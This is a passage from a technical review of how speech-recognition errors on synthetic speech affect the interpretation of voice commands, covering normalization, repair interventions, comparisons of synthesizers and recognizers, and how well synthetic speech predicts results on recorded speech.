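Six errors are on both the frequent and the harmful list for FastSpeech 2, and four are on both lists for Tacotron 2. In all of them, the recognizer appears to have transcribed the right words but written them differently from MASSIVE, as in "pm" for "p. m.", "cnn" for "c. n. n.", "9am" for "nine am" and "to-do" for "to do". Such formatting differences appear to account for about eight of the 20 most harmful errors with FastSpeech 2 and six of the 20 with Tacotron 2.

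Their high rank has two possible explanations. The NLU model may interpret "pm" less accurately than "p. m.", which would be a real weakness. Or it may extract the time correctly from both texts, but the strict comparison of slot values treats "10 pm" and "ten p. m." as different. Kubis and colleagues don't say whether the lists are based on domains, intents or slots, so it is unclear which explanation applies.

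Normalizing both texts before aligning them would remove some of these differences. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) describes the two normalizers that come with Whisper. The basic one converts text to lower case, deletes anything in brackets, and replaces punctuation and symbols with spaces. The English one also expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones, writes numbers as digits, and removes full stops that are not followed by a number. Applying these rules to some of the listed errors gives:

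| Transcript | Reference text | After normalizing | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ten | 10 / 10 | yes |
| to-do | to do | to do / to do | yes |
| pm | p. m. | pm / p m | no |
| ollie | olly | ollie / olly | no |
| max | macs | max / macs | no |

"Max" should remain an error because it is a different word from "macs". "Pm" should not count as an error, so a team testing on MASSIVE would need an extra rule for abbreviations written with spaces between the letters, such as "p m". The English normalizer's number rules don't apply to the 50 other languages in MASSIVE, which would need their own.

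### When formatting is a real fault

A formatting difference is a real fault if the deployed NLU model or the software after it handles the recognizer's format badly. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) tested a BERT model on ATIS, a dataset of flight queries written mostly in lower case. Putting the test queries in capitals reduced intent accuracy from 97.9% to 72.2% and slot F1 from 94.5% to 22.7%, although the words were the same. Capitalizing half of the words in the training data raised the scores on the capitalized queries to 98.2% and 94.9%, but lowered the scores on the original queries by about one point.

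The software that carries out the command may also require a particular format. *Improving Robustness of Neural Inverse Text Normalization* (2023) notes that scheduling by date and searching by address often rely on written forms such as digits. Some recognizers usually produce digits but occasionally write a number as words, so a calendar program that accepts only "10" would sometimes fail.

A team should therefore not normalize the transcript before giving it to the NLU model, unless the deployed assistant does the same. It can normalize separate copies of the texts to count errors and compare slot values. To measure the effect of formatting, it can run the NLU model on both the original and the normalized transcript. If the results differ in more than the format of the slot values, formatting caused the difference, not a misheard word.

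Normalization can also remove information that a language model needs. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, studied this for dialogue acts, the functions of utterances in a conversation, such as asking a question or signalling agreement. They prepared nine versions of transcripts of telephone conversations, meetings and call-centre dialogues, then trained and tested six classifiers on each version. Because the training and test texts had the same format, a lower score meant that normalization had removed useful information, not that the classifier was unfamiliar with the format.

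The heaviest normalization removed punctuation, capitals and hesitation sounds such as "um". It lowered the macro-averaged F1 of neural classifiers in all 75 comparisons, which covered five models on three datasets, with five training runs each. On the meeting data, for example, it lowered the score of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, from 0.593 to 0.485. Removing only the hesitation sounds and short responses lowered it to 0.550.

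The losses had different causes. The simplest classifier discarded punctuation by default, so removing it beforehand seemed to have no effect. When Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam changed these settings, removing punctuation lowered the classifier's score on the meetings by 0.078. In the call-centre data, the list of sounds to remove included responses such as "uh-huh", and removing them left 38 of the 50 utterances in one class empty. When the list contained only "um", "uh" and "erm", the loss on this data almost disappeared for most of the neural models. A milder normalization that kept punctuation and hesitations changed the scores by at most 0.013 on the telephone and call-centre data.

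Single commands contain fewer of these signals than conversations do, so intents and slots are probably less sensitive to such changes. But the study is a good reason to test each normalization rule separately.

### Repairing one type of word at a time

Shapira and colleagues use interventions instead of a regression. Their framework, ENDow, measures the effect of transcription noise on a downstream task, meaning any task that a language model performs on the transcript. If repairing certain words improves the results, those errors must have contributed to the damage. The procedure has five steps:

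1. A synthesizer, Tortoise, reads the reference texts aloud in one voice.
2. Software adds the echo of a simulated room and mixes in office noise at five levels, from 10 dB quieter than the speech to 10 dB louder.
3. A small English version of Whisper transcribes the clean and noisy audio. With the reference text, this gives seven noise levels, with WERs from 0 to about 0.9.
4. Software aligns each transcript with the reference text and corrects every error that involves the chosen type of word. The seven repairs cover nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, all four of these together (content words), all other words, and named entities such as people and places.
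5. A language model performs the task on every version of the transcript.

The repairs need the reference text, which an assistant would not have in use, so they are only a research tool. They can also produce odd sentences. In one example, the speaker said "a few weeks or months", the transcript had "the new songs", and repairing the nouns gave "the new weeks months".

Shapira and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2023 and 2024. The tasks were summarizing meetings, answering questions about court cases and interviews, and classifying dialogue acts in meetings. The models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, and none of the tasks involves intents or slots.

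### How much noise the models tolerated

Shapira and colleagues calculate the noise-toleration point, mentioned earlier, from confidence intervals. Let $s(w)$ be the average task score at a WER of $w$, and $m(w)$ its margin of error, $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ scores. The noise-toleration point $w^t$ is the lowest WER at which the top of the confidence interval meets the bottom of the interval for perfect text:

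$$s(w^t) + m(w^t) = s(0) - m(0).$$

The study tests only a few noise levels, so they draw straight lines between them to find this point.

| Task and measure | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preference | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-2 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Questions, fuzzy match | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Questions, exact match | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
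| Dialogue acts, macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The earlier tolerance of about 0.2 for summaries comes from the first row, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two summaries was better. ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a human-written one, gives much higher values. GPT-4o-mini compared only summaries by the same model at different noise levels, so the preference scores measure how quickly a model's summaries get worse, but not which model writes the best ones.

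A high toleration point can also mean that a model does the task badly even on perfect text, so errors can't lower its score much. Shapira and colleagues give this explanation for dialogue acts, where the four models scored lower than an earlier specialized system that had to choose among many more classes. In question answering, the two best models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, tolerated the least noise.

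A larger test set also shrinks the margins of error, so losses become detectable at a lower WER. Requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap is stricter than an ordinary significance test, and it doesn't account for all noise levels using the same test items. A paired test would probably find significant losses at lower WERs.

Exact match in question answering is the closest of these measures to slot filling, because the model has to copy a short piece of text without mistakes. The two better models tolerated a WER of only 0.03 to 0.04 on this measure. Slots may be similarly sensitive, although answering a question about a long interview is a very different task from interpreting a voice command.

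### Which repairs helped most

Repairing all content words helps more than repairing only names, but it also corrects many more errors. The cleaning-effectiveness score takes this into account. At noise level $i$, repair $j$ lowers the WER by $\Delta w_{ij}$ and changes the task score from $s_{i0}$ to $s_{ij}$. With $s$ as the score on the reference text, the effectiveness at that level is

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(s_{ij} - s_{i0})/s}{\sqrt{\Delta w_{ij} + \varepsilon}},$$

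where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The paper prints the difference in the numerator the other way round, which would make improvements negative and contradict its own description.) The final score for a repair is the average over all $k+1$ sets of transcribed audio, here six:

$$\text{CES}_j = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} e_{ij}.$$

For example, suppose the score on perfect text is 0.80. If repairing nouns lowers the WER by 0.09 and raises the score by 0.06, its effectiveness is $0.075/0.3 = 0.25$. If repairing names lowers the WER by 0.01 and raises the score by 0.03, its effectiveness is $0.0375/0.1 \approx 0.38$. Repairing names raises the score half as much in total, but more per correction. The square root reduces this advantage, since without it repairing names would be more than four times as effective as repairing nouns.

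| Repaired words | Summaries, GPT-4o-mini | Questions, GPT-4o-mini | Dialogue acts, GPT-4o-mini | Dialogue acts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| Nouns | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| All content words | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| All other words | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Adjectives | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Verbs | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
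| Adverbs | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The figures for summaries use the preference score, those for questions fuzzy match, and those for dialogue acts macro F1. On summaries and questions, where the language model reads a long transcript, repairing named entities was most effective in seven of the eight combinations of task and model. The exception was Llama 3.1 on summaries, where repairing nouns ranked first and named entities fifth. Repairing nouns was also among the more effective repairs for most models, while repairing verbs and adverbs usually helped little.

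For dialogue acts, function words such as "what" and "so" mattered more. Repairing all non-content words, the group that includes them, improved macro F1 for all four models. Named entities had the highest score with GPT-4o-mini but a negative score with the other three models. The high score came mainly from the cleaner transcripts, where a few corrections produced a large gain.

The results for this task depend on the choice of measure. When Shapira and colleagues used accuracy instead of macro F1, almost all the repairs had negative scores, including the repair of function words for all four models. Correcting a transcript should rarely make it harder to understand, so these scores probably reflect the models' poor performance on the task more than the effects of the errors. The results for names in summaries and question answering are more reliable because they hold across several models.

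### Applying repairs to intents and slots

The same kind of intervention would work on voice commands and could test the errors that the regression identifies as harmful. A team could correct "emmy" to "amy" in every affected transcript, leave all other errors, and count how many NLU results recover. Neither Kubis and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues did this, but it needs no new audio, and most commands contain only a few errors.

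Repairing errors one at a time can mislead when two errors are each enough to make a result wrong. If the team repairs only "emmy" in the email command, a strict comparison still rejects the time "10". If it repairs only "10", the name is still wrong. Both repairs then seem useless, even though together they fix the command. The team can avoid this by scoring each slot separately or by trying every combination of repairs. The four edits in this command give 16 versions of the text, including the original transcript and the reference text.

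## Results across speech synthesizers and recognizers

Kubis and colleagues ran their round trip with every combination of two synthesizers and two recognizers. The choice of recognizer mattered far more than the choice of synthesizer. But the two recognizers differed greatly, while the synthesizers shared a voice and a vocoder.

### The 2023 results in full

The experiment used three separate XLM-R models, one each for domains, intents and slots, fine-tuned on the 11,515 English training commands in MASSIVE. Kubis and colleagues acknowledge that a joint model has advantages, but they wanted to see how recognition errors affect each task on its own. With Whisper as the recognizer, the standard measures fell as follows:

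| Measure | Reference text | After FastSpeech 2 | After Tacotron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain accuracy | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Intent accuracy | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Slot F1 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

For wav2vec 2.0 they don't publish these standard measures, but they do give the robustness scores and the numbers of changed results. The number of changed texts follows from these in the same way as for Whisper, and so do the losses in the last two rows here:

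| Out of 2,974 commands | Whisper, FastSpeech 2 | Whisper, Tacotron 2 | wav2vec 2.0, FastSpeech 2 | wav2vec 2.0, Tacotron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts changed | 1,150 | 1,212 | 2,170 | 2,072 |
| Domains changed | 163 | 133 | 471 | 404 |
| Intents changed | 228 | 188 | 672 | 569 |
| Slots changed | 760 | 768 | 1,511 | 1,440 |
| Fall in intent accuracy (points) | 5.4 | 3.9 | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| Fall in commands with all slots correct (points) | 16.2 | 16.2 | 35.6 | 33.4 |

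### More changed texts, fewer changed intents

With Whisper, Tacotron 2 changed 62 more texts than FastSpeech 2 but 40 fewer intents, probably because the errors with Tacotron 2 were smaller on average. In a separate run on prompts from SLURP, Whisper's WER was 11.2% on Tacotron 2's speech and 11.7% on FastSpeech 2's. Five of the 20 most frequent errors with Tacotron 2 were extra function words such as "a", "in" and "the", compared with three for FastSpeech 2. Whisper also wrote "at" for "add" with both synthesizers, but this error ranked fourth for FastSpeech 2 and ninth for Tacotron 2. "Add" is often the word that identifies the intent, as in a request to add something to a shopping list.

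Chance may also explain some of the difference. If the two runs were independent, a difference of 40 commands would be about twice its standard error. Both runs used the same commands, so a paired test would be better, but it requires the results for each command.

With wav2vec 2.0, FastSpeech 2 changed 98 more texts than Tacotron 2, reversing the order seen with Whisper. FastSpeech 2 changed about a fifth more intents than Tacotron 2 with each recognizer.

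### The effect of the recognizer

An average of 208 intents changed with Whisper and about 620 with wav2vec 2.0 across the two synthesizers. Across the two recognizers, an average of 450 changed with FastSpeech 2 and about 380 with Tacotron 2. In an analysis of variance on the four counts, the recognizer accounts for 96.5% of the variation, the synthesizer for 2.9%, and the interaction between them for 0.6%. One run per combination isn't enough to distinguish the interaction from chance.

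The recognizer affects intents in two ways. With FastSpeech 2, wav2vec 2.0 changed 1.9 times as many texts as Whisper, and each changed text was 1.6 times as likely to have a different intent:

$$\frac{672}{228} \approx 2.9 \approx \underbrace{\frac{2170}{1150}}_{1.9} \times \underbrace{\frac{672/2170}{228/1150}}_{1.6}.$$

For slots, the second factor is only 1.05. About two thirds of Whisper's changes already altered the slots, so wav2vec 2.0 could not do much worse.

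The large gap between the two recognizers in these figures is not surprising, because the comparison used the large version of Whisper and a small "base" version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned only on audiobooks. Two strong recognizers from 2026 would probably differ much less.

The choice of synthesizer can affect the number of false alarms more than the choice of recognizer when the synthesizers vary in quality. Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, combined four synthesizers with five recognizers. The synthesizers ranged from eSpeak, whose speech the researchers rated 1.6 out of 5, to Google's service and GlowTTS, both rated 4.6. On sentences from LJ Speech, the total number of false alarms differed by a factor of 2.9 between the best and worst synthesizers and 2.1 between the recognizers.

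### How much is output format?

Whisper writes "ten" as "10" and wav2vec 2.0 doesn't, so part of the difference between them could come from formatting. The blind listening check, which Kubis and colleagues repeated for wav2vec 2.0, offers an estimate. It covered a tenth of the changed texts, so multiplying the counts by ten gives rough figures for the whole test set:

| Text closer to the recording | Whisper, FastSpeech 2 | Whisper, Tacotron 2 | wav2vec 2.0, FastSpeech 2 | wav2vec 2.0, Tacotron 2 |
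|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 660 | 730 | 1,830 | 1,710 |
| Transcript | 160 | 190 | 180 | 190 |
| Both equally close | 330 | 290 | 160 | 170 |

The last row should contain most of the formatting differences, along with pairs such as "olly" and "ollie". It covers about a quarter of Whisper's changes but only 8% of wav2vec 2.0's. With FastSpeech 2, wav2vec 2.0 changed 1.9 times as many texts as Whisper, or about 2.5 times as many when the texts in this row are excluded. Formatting therefore makes the gap between the two recognizers look smaller than it is.

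It has the opposite effect on the harm per changed text, because harmless changes lower Whisper's rate. With FastSpeech 2, the intent changed in 20% of the texts that Whisper altered and 31% of those that wav2vec 2.0 altered. If none of the equally close texts changed an intent, excluding them raises these rates to 28% and 33%, which removes about half of the gap. With Tacotron 2, excluding them shrinks the gap by only a fifth.

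Formatting may cause many of the slot errors with Whisper, since a strict comparison rejects "10" in place of "ten". At most, all 330 equally close texts could be among the 760 commands whose slots changed with FastSpeech 2, but the true number is certainly lower because "olly" is rarely part of a slot. Still, Whisper's slot F1 of 0.61 probably understates how many details it got right.

Lau and colleagues avoided most of this problem by converting numerals to words, expanding abbreviations, and removing capitals and most punctuation before comparing texts. That works for counting recognition errors, but a model that interprets the text may need the original format, as Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam found with punctuation.

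### Are the synthesizers interchangeable?

The synthesizer had probably misread the command in about one in seven of the texts that Whisper changed. The share was lower with wav2vec 2.0, at about one in eleven, but the estimated number of such texts was between 160 and 190 in all four combinations, or about 6% of the test set. A similar number is expected if the fault is in the audio, because changing the recognizer doesn't change how the synthesizer reads a command. But each estimate is based on fewer than 20 recordings, so the close agreement is partly luck.

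When Whisper was the recognizer, the annotator judged that 86% of FastSpeech 2 recordings and 84% of Tacotron 2 recordings were at least as close to the reference text as to the transcript. Kubis and colleagues conclude from this similarity that the two synthesizers "can be used interchangeably". That is reasonable for a rough estimate of total slot damage, since the counts with Whisper were 760 and 768. It is less convincing for intents, because FastSpeech 2 changed a fifth more of them. The two synthesizers could also misread different commands even if they misread the same number.

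The choice of synthesizer also affects which errors the regression ranks as most harmful. With Whisper, the top-20 lists for the two synthesizers share only four errors. All four are differences of spelling or format, such as "pm" for "p. m." and "today's" for "todays", so a team looking for misheard words to fix would get two entirely different lists. Some of the disagreement is noise in the rankings of rare errors, but the lists of frequent errors, which are more stable, also share only 11 of 20 entries.

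The experiment by Kubis and colleagues used a single voice, so it couldn't show what happens when the speaker changes. For the same reason, *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of voice-cloning models that calculates its margins of error by resampling whole speakers, gives no margin for an accent that has only one speaker. Kubis and colleagues also caution that other synthesizers and recognizers might give different results.

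### More architectures, engines and voices

Rossenbach, Schlüter and Sakti, in *On the Problem of Text-To-Speech Model Selection for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared synthesizer architectures more systematically. They kept the encoder, the prediction of durations, the training data and the conversion to a waveform the same, and changed only the decoder, which generates the spectrogram. A recognizer then transcribed the speech:

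| Decoder | WER on synthetic speech (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, similar to FastSpeech 2 | 1.6 |
| Recurrent, all frames in parallel | 1.7 |
| Recurrent, frame by frame, similar to a later version of Tacotron | 2.5 |
| Flow-based (Glow-TTS) | 10.8 |
| Diffusion-based (Grad-TTS) | 15.1 |

The decoders most like the two in the 2023 experiment have similar WERs, 1.6% and 2.5%, while the other two families have much higher ones. The diffusion model sometimes produced only noise for very short texts, which would be a serious fault in a test with one-word commands. Both high figures come from small models trained on 100 hours of audiobooks, so they are weak evidence about current flow or diffusion systems. But the experiment shows that changing the decoder alone can change WER a great deal.

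The synthesizer with the lowest WER is not necessarily the best stand-in for users, because its speech may be easier to recognize than theirs. In *Evaluating Speech Synthesis by Training Recognizers on Synthetic Speech*, Alharthi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used Whisper to transcribe speech from three synthesizers. Whisper's WER was lower on YourTTS (22.1%) than on MQTTS (29.4%), but human listeners rated MQTTS as more natural and more intelligible. Whisper's WER on StyleTTS was 18.7%, lower than the 20.6% it had on the human recordings.

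The choice of voice can affect WER as much as the choice of engine. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) compared human recordings of 507 Turkish sentences with versions read by three voice-cloning engines. With XTTS-v2, WER was 5.7 points lower than for the human recordings when using the engine's built-in voices, 7.9 points lower with the built-in voice closest in pitch to the original speaker, and 0.5 points higher with a clone of that speaker. Changing only the voice moved WER by up to 8.4 points. When each engine used its built-in voices, the average distance from the human WER was 5.3 points for XTTS-v2 and 13.4 for VoxCPM2, a difference of 8.1 points.

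Even the same voice reading the same sentence can give different results. Tuncer and colleagues generated one set of clones twice with different random seeds, then ranked the sentences in each version by how many errors the recognizers made. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.69. A sentence that looks hard in one rendering may be easy in another, so a single rendering isn't enough to separate sentences that are hard because of that rendering from those that are hard for other reasons.

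The combined effect of voice and synthesizer is less clear. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), in which a language model judged the speech, compared several voices within each of four synthesizers. Pronunciation varied less between voices than any other quality it measured, because pronunciation depends more on the synthesizer. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026) examined the short recordings from which a synthesizer clones a voice. The recordings that gave a good likeness of the speaker were largely the same across four synthesizers, but those that gave intelligible speech were not. A voice that is clear with one synthesizer may therefore be a poor choice for another, and a team that uses a different set of voices for each synthesizer can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the synthesizer.

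### Errors that depend on the pairing

Which of two recognizers produces fewer false alarms can depend on the synthesizer. In Lau and colleagues' tests on LJ Speech sentences, wav2vec 2.0 produced 850 false alarms when Google's synthesizer read the text, and DeepSpeech2, an older recognizer, produced 1,223. With the other three synthesizers, wav2vec 2.0 produced more false alarms than DeepSpeech2.

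Rankings are more stable when recognizers differ widely in performance. Tuncer and colleagues cite their own earlier study of nine Turkish engines, in which synthetic test sets preserved the order of the recognizers. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when a team has to choose between two recognizers that perform similarly.

A recognizer can also hide a synthesizer's mistakes. In *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, Luo and Wan (2026) had reviewers listen to synthetic Chinese news. In one example, the synthesizer read the snooker score "13-11" as a range, "thirteen to eleven", but the recognizer still wrote "13-11". The reviewers found 97 recordings in which at least one recognizer hid a misreading like this. Qwen3-ASR, which is built on a language model, hid 40 of them, and Paraformer hid two. Luo and Wan chose texts that were likely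 to cause such problems, so these counts don't indicate how common hidden misreadings are. One synthesizer misread 55 of the 110 texts, and the other misread 78.

In a round trip, a synthesizer can misread a command and the recognizer can still return the original text. The robustness scores exclude such commands, and so did the 2023 listening check, which included only commands whose text had changed. The estimate that the synthesizers misread about 6% of the commands is therefore probably too low.

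Another kind of coupling arises when a recognizer helps to choose the audio. Many systems generate several versions of a sentence and keep the one that a recognizer transcribes best, a method called best-of-N. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, tested this with the synthesizer F5-TTS on 1,127 sentences. One recognizer chose among three versions of each, and a different recognizer then measured the WER. The table gives the improvement as a share of what a perfect choice would have achieved:

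| Recognizer that chose the audio | Measured by Whisper large-v3 (%) | Measured by a large wav2vec 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distil-Whisper, a compressed Whisper | 26.0 | 18.2 |
| Small wav2vec 2.0 | 7.9 | 26.1 |

Each recognizer's choices scored best when a related recognizer measured the WER. However, the two methods of choosing differed by no more than 0.11 points of WER, and the study covers only one synthesizer. The cause is also uncertain. Two members of the Whisper family had almost identical internal representations of the audio but tended to rank the methods differently, so similar representations alone don't explain the effect. Yu and Kang recommend reporting WER from at least two unrelated families of recognizer.

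Kubis and colleagues didn't select their audio, so this bias doesn't affect their results. It would affect a team that discards recordings as bad whenever the recognizer under test gets them wrong. Such a filter also removes the errors the test is supposed to find. Human listeners or an unrelated recognizer should do the screening.

*Measuring the Verifier's Floor* shows how to use several recognizers for this purpose. It attributes a missing word to the synthesizer only if none of three recognizers recognizes the word in any synthetic version, but at least one recognizes it in a human recording. For example, all three transcribed "Phoebe" as something like "fuby" or "pube", but only one wrote "tess" for "Tessa". This rule reduced the apparent error of F5-TTS from 0.63% of words with a single recognizer to 0.22%. Up to half of the remaining errors may be spelling variants, so people still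 need to check the results, though the method gives them less to check. A team without human recordings could still apply the synthetic-speech part of the rule.

### A design that separates the effects

The version of the round trip in TextAttack uses one synthesizer and one recognizer by default, so it produces a single cell of a table like the one for 2023. Separating the effects requires a fully crossed design, in which every synthesizer reads every command in every voice and every recognizer transcribes all the recordings. A practical version might look like this:

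| Factor | Number | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 300 | random sample from the test set |
| Synthesizers | 4 | different architectures, all able to clone voices |
| Voices | 8 | the same eight speakers for every synthesizer |
| Renderings | 3 | different random seeds |
| Recognizers | 3 | unrelated families, including the one in the product |

This gives 300 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 28,800 recordings, or about 24 hours of audio at three seconds each, and 86,400 transcripts. The full MASSIVE test set would need ten times as much. Sampling the commands is a better way to reduce the workload than dropping voices or renderings, because the test needs both to measure how much they vary.

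Let $Y$ be 1 if the intent after the round trip differs from the intent before it, and 0 otherwise, including when the text didn't change. For command $i$, synthesizer $s$, voice $j$, rendering $k$ and recognizer $r$, a mixed-effects logistic regression could take the form

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_r + \gamma_{sr} + c_i + b_{is} + d_{ir} + v_j + w_{sj} + a_{isjk}.$$

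| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_s$, $\beta_r$ | overall effect of each synthesizer and recognizer |
| $\gamma_{sr}$ | coupling between a synthesizer and a recognizer |
| $c_i$ | commands that are hard in every combination |
| $b_{is}$ | commands that one synthesizer regularly misreads |
| $d_{ir}$ | commands that one recognizer regularly gets wrong |
| $v_j$, $w_{sj}$ | voices that are hard in general, or only with one synthesizer |
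| $a_{isjk}$ | peculiarities of a single recording |

The terms $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed effects, estimated separately for each named system. The other terms are random effects, for which the model estimates a variance, because the commands and voices are samples from much larger populations. Comparing these variances with the spread of the fixed effects shows where the differences come from. If $b_{is}$ varies a lot and $a_{isjk}$ very little, the team should add synthesizers rather than more renderings, and in the opposite case it should render each command more often.

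Studies of related problems have also used mixed-effects models. *Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors* (2019) modelled how much recognition errors damage translations, with random effects for the recognizer and the difficulty of each utterance. *WhisTLE* (2025) used one to test whether several ways of adapting a recognizer interact.

Two additions would help separate effects that the model can't separate by itself. The earlier comparison between original and normalized transcripts would show the effect of format. The second addition is a listening check on a sample from every combination of synthesizer and recognizer, including commands whose text didn't change. Luo and Wan's reviewers judged each recording before they looked at the transcript, which is safer than showing the listener both texts at once, as was done in 2023.

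A team that can't change its recognizer could leave out the other two recognizers and spend the effort on testing more voices. The model would then lose $\beta_r$, $\gamma_{sr}$ and $d_{ir}$, so the team couldn't distinguish a command that its recognizer finds hard from one that is hard for any system. That distinction may not matter much for deciding what to fix in that product.

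## How well synthetic speech predicts results on recorded speech

A synthetic speech round trip is useful only to the extent that its results match those on recorded speech. Kubis and colleagues checked this using the recordings in SLURP. Synthetic and recorded speech gave similar robustness scores when Whisper was the recognizer, but the scores for domains and intents differed widely with wav2vec 2.0.

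### Robustness scores on SLURP

Kubis and colleagues put the SLURP prompts through the round trip with both synthesizers, then ran the same recognizer and NLU models on the matching recordings. The table gives $R_1$, the share of correctly interpreted commands that are still interpreted correctly when the recognizer changes their text.

| Recognizer and task | Recorded speech | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 |
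|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, domains | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Whisper, intents | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Whisper, slots | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| wav2vec 2.0, domains | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| wav2vec 2.0, intents | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| wav2vec 2.0, slots | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With Whisper, the six robustness scores for synthetic speech differ from those for recordings by 0.03 on average and at most 0.08. Kubis and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech can replace recordings.

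Whisper's word error rate was 0.16 on the recordings and 0.11 to 0.12 on the synthetic speech. The scores mostly don't reflect this difference because they cover only commands whose text changed. Slot scores are even higher on the recordings than on the synthetic speech, although Whisper made more errors on the recordings.

Kubis and colleagues don't publish the number of changed texts for SLURP, but suppose Whisper changes the text of 40% of the commands read by FastSpeech 2 and 55% of the recorded ones. The published values of $R_{123}$ for intents are 0.80 and 0.82, so the intent would change in about 8% of all synthetic commands and 10% of all recorded ones. The synthetic test would have the worse score even though a smaller share of its commands changed intent.

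The wav2vec 2.0 results in the paper's appendix are a more serious problem. The six scores differ from those on recorded speech by 0.09 on average, three times as much as with Whisper. The largest gap is 0.15, for domains with Tacotron 2. When wav2vec 2.0 changed the text of a command whose domain had been correct, the domain became wrong 33% of the time on recorded speech but only 18% of the time on Tacotron 2's speech.

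The slot scores for synthetic and recorded speech agree to within about 0.01, but this is weak evidence that synthetic speech predicts results on recorded speech. About 70% of the changed texts have changed slots with either kind of audio, so the scores could not differ much.

A likely cause of the gap is that the synthetic speech resembles the audiobooks wav2vec 2.0 was trained on. Whisper was trained on much more varied data, so the change from synthetic speech to speech recorded in a real room probably affected it less.

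The paper's abstract says that replacing recordings with synthetic speech "does not change the outcomes" significantly, which is a fair description of the robustness scores with Whisper but not with wav2vec 2.0. Synthetic speech also reduced Whisper's lead over wav2vec 2.0 in $R_1$ for intents, from 0.24 on recordings to 0.10 or 0.11. A team comparing the two recognizers on synthetic speech would have picked the right one but underestimated the benefit by more than half.

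### Voice and wording in DSTC11

The SLURP speakers read the same words as the synthesizers, so that comparison leaves out how people phrase their own requests. *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* (Soltau, Shafran and colleagues, 2022) describes a public challenge on spoken dialogue that used three spoken versions of MultiWOZ, a dataset of written conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains. In one version, a synthesizer read the user's turns; in another, crowd workers read them; and in the last, crowd workers rephrased them while keeping names and times.

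The task was dialogue state tracking, or keeping a record of every slot the user has filled so far. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns after which the whole record is correct, so it is as strict as exact match is for single commands.

Many slot values in the original test set also occurred in the training set, and trackers had memorized them. One tracker received "i want to go to new york" and returned Cambridge as the destination. Such a model can appear robust to recognition errors because it outputs memorized values instead of what the user said. The organizers therefore first replaced the names and shifted the times in the test data, which lowered that tracker's accuracy on written text from 55.4% to 20.8%.

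The table shows the results of the organizers' largest tracker, an 11-billion-parameter language model, with Whisper as the recognizer. They trained the tracker either on written dialogues or on Whisper's transcripts of synthetic speech.

| Input to the tracker | Trained on written text (%) | Trained on transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | 52.7 | 45.3 |
| Synthetic speech | 35.6 | 41.3 |
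| People reading the text | 32.3 | 35.5 |
| People rephrasing the text | 30.9 | 34.3 |

Replacing synthetic speech with recordings of people reading the same words lowers joint goal accuracy by 3.3 points for one tracker and 5.8 for the other. When people rephrase the text instead of reading it, accuracy falls by a further 1.4 and 1.2 points. In this test, changing the voice and recording conditions lowered accuracy more than changing the wording did.

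Wording may still matter for real assistants. The workers saw the written turn before they rephrased it, and Soltau and colleagues note that their data contains fewer corrections and other disfluencies than natural conversation. They also discarded recordings that their own recognizer transcribed badly, including those where it missed more than a quarter of the words. The remaining human speech was therefore easier to recognize than what a deployed system would receive, so the true gap between synthetic and human speech is probably larger than the measured one.

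The share of the accuracy loss that shows up with synthetic speech depends on the tracker. The tracker trained on written text was 20.4 points less accurate on people reading aloud than on text, and 17.1 points less accurate on synthetic speech. For the tracker trained on transcripts of synthetic speech, the drops were 9.8 and 4.0 points. Training on those transcripts raised accuracy by 5.7 points on synthetic speech but only 3.2 points on people reading, so a team that tested only on synthetic speech would have overestimated the improvement by almost 80%.

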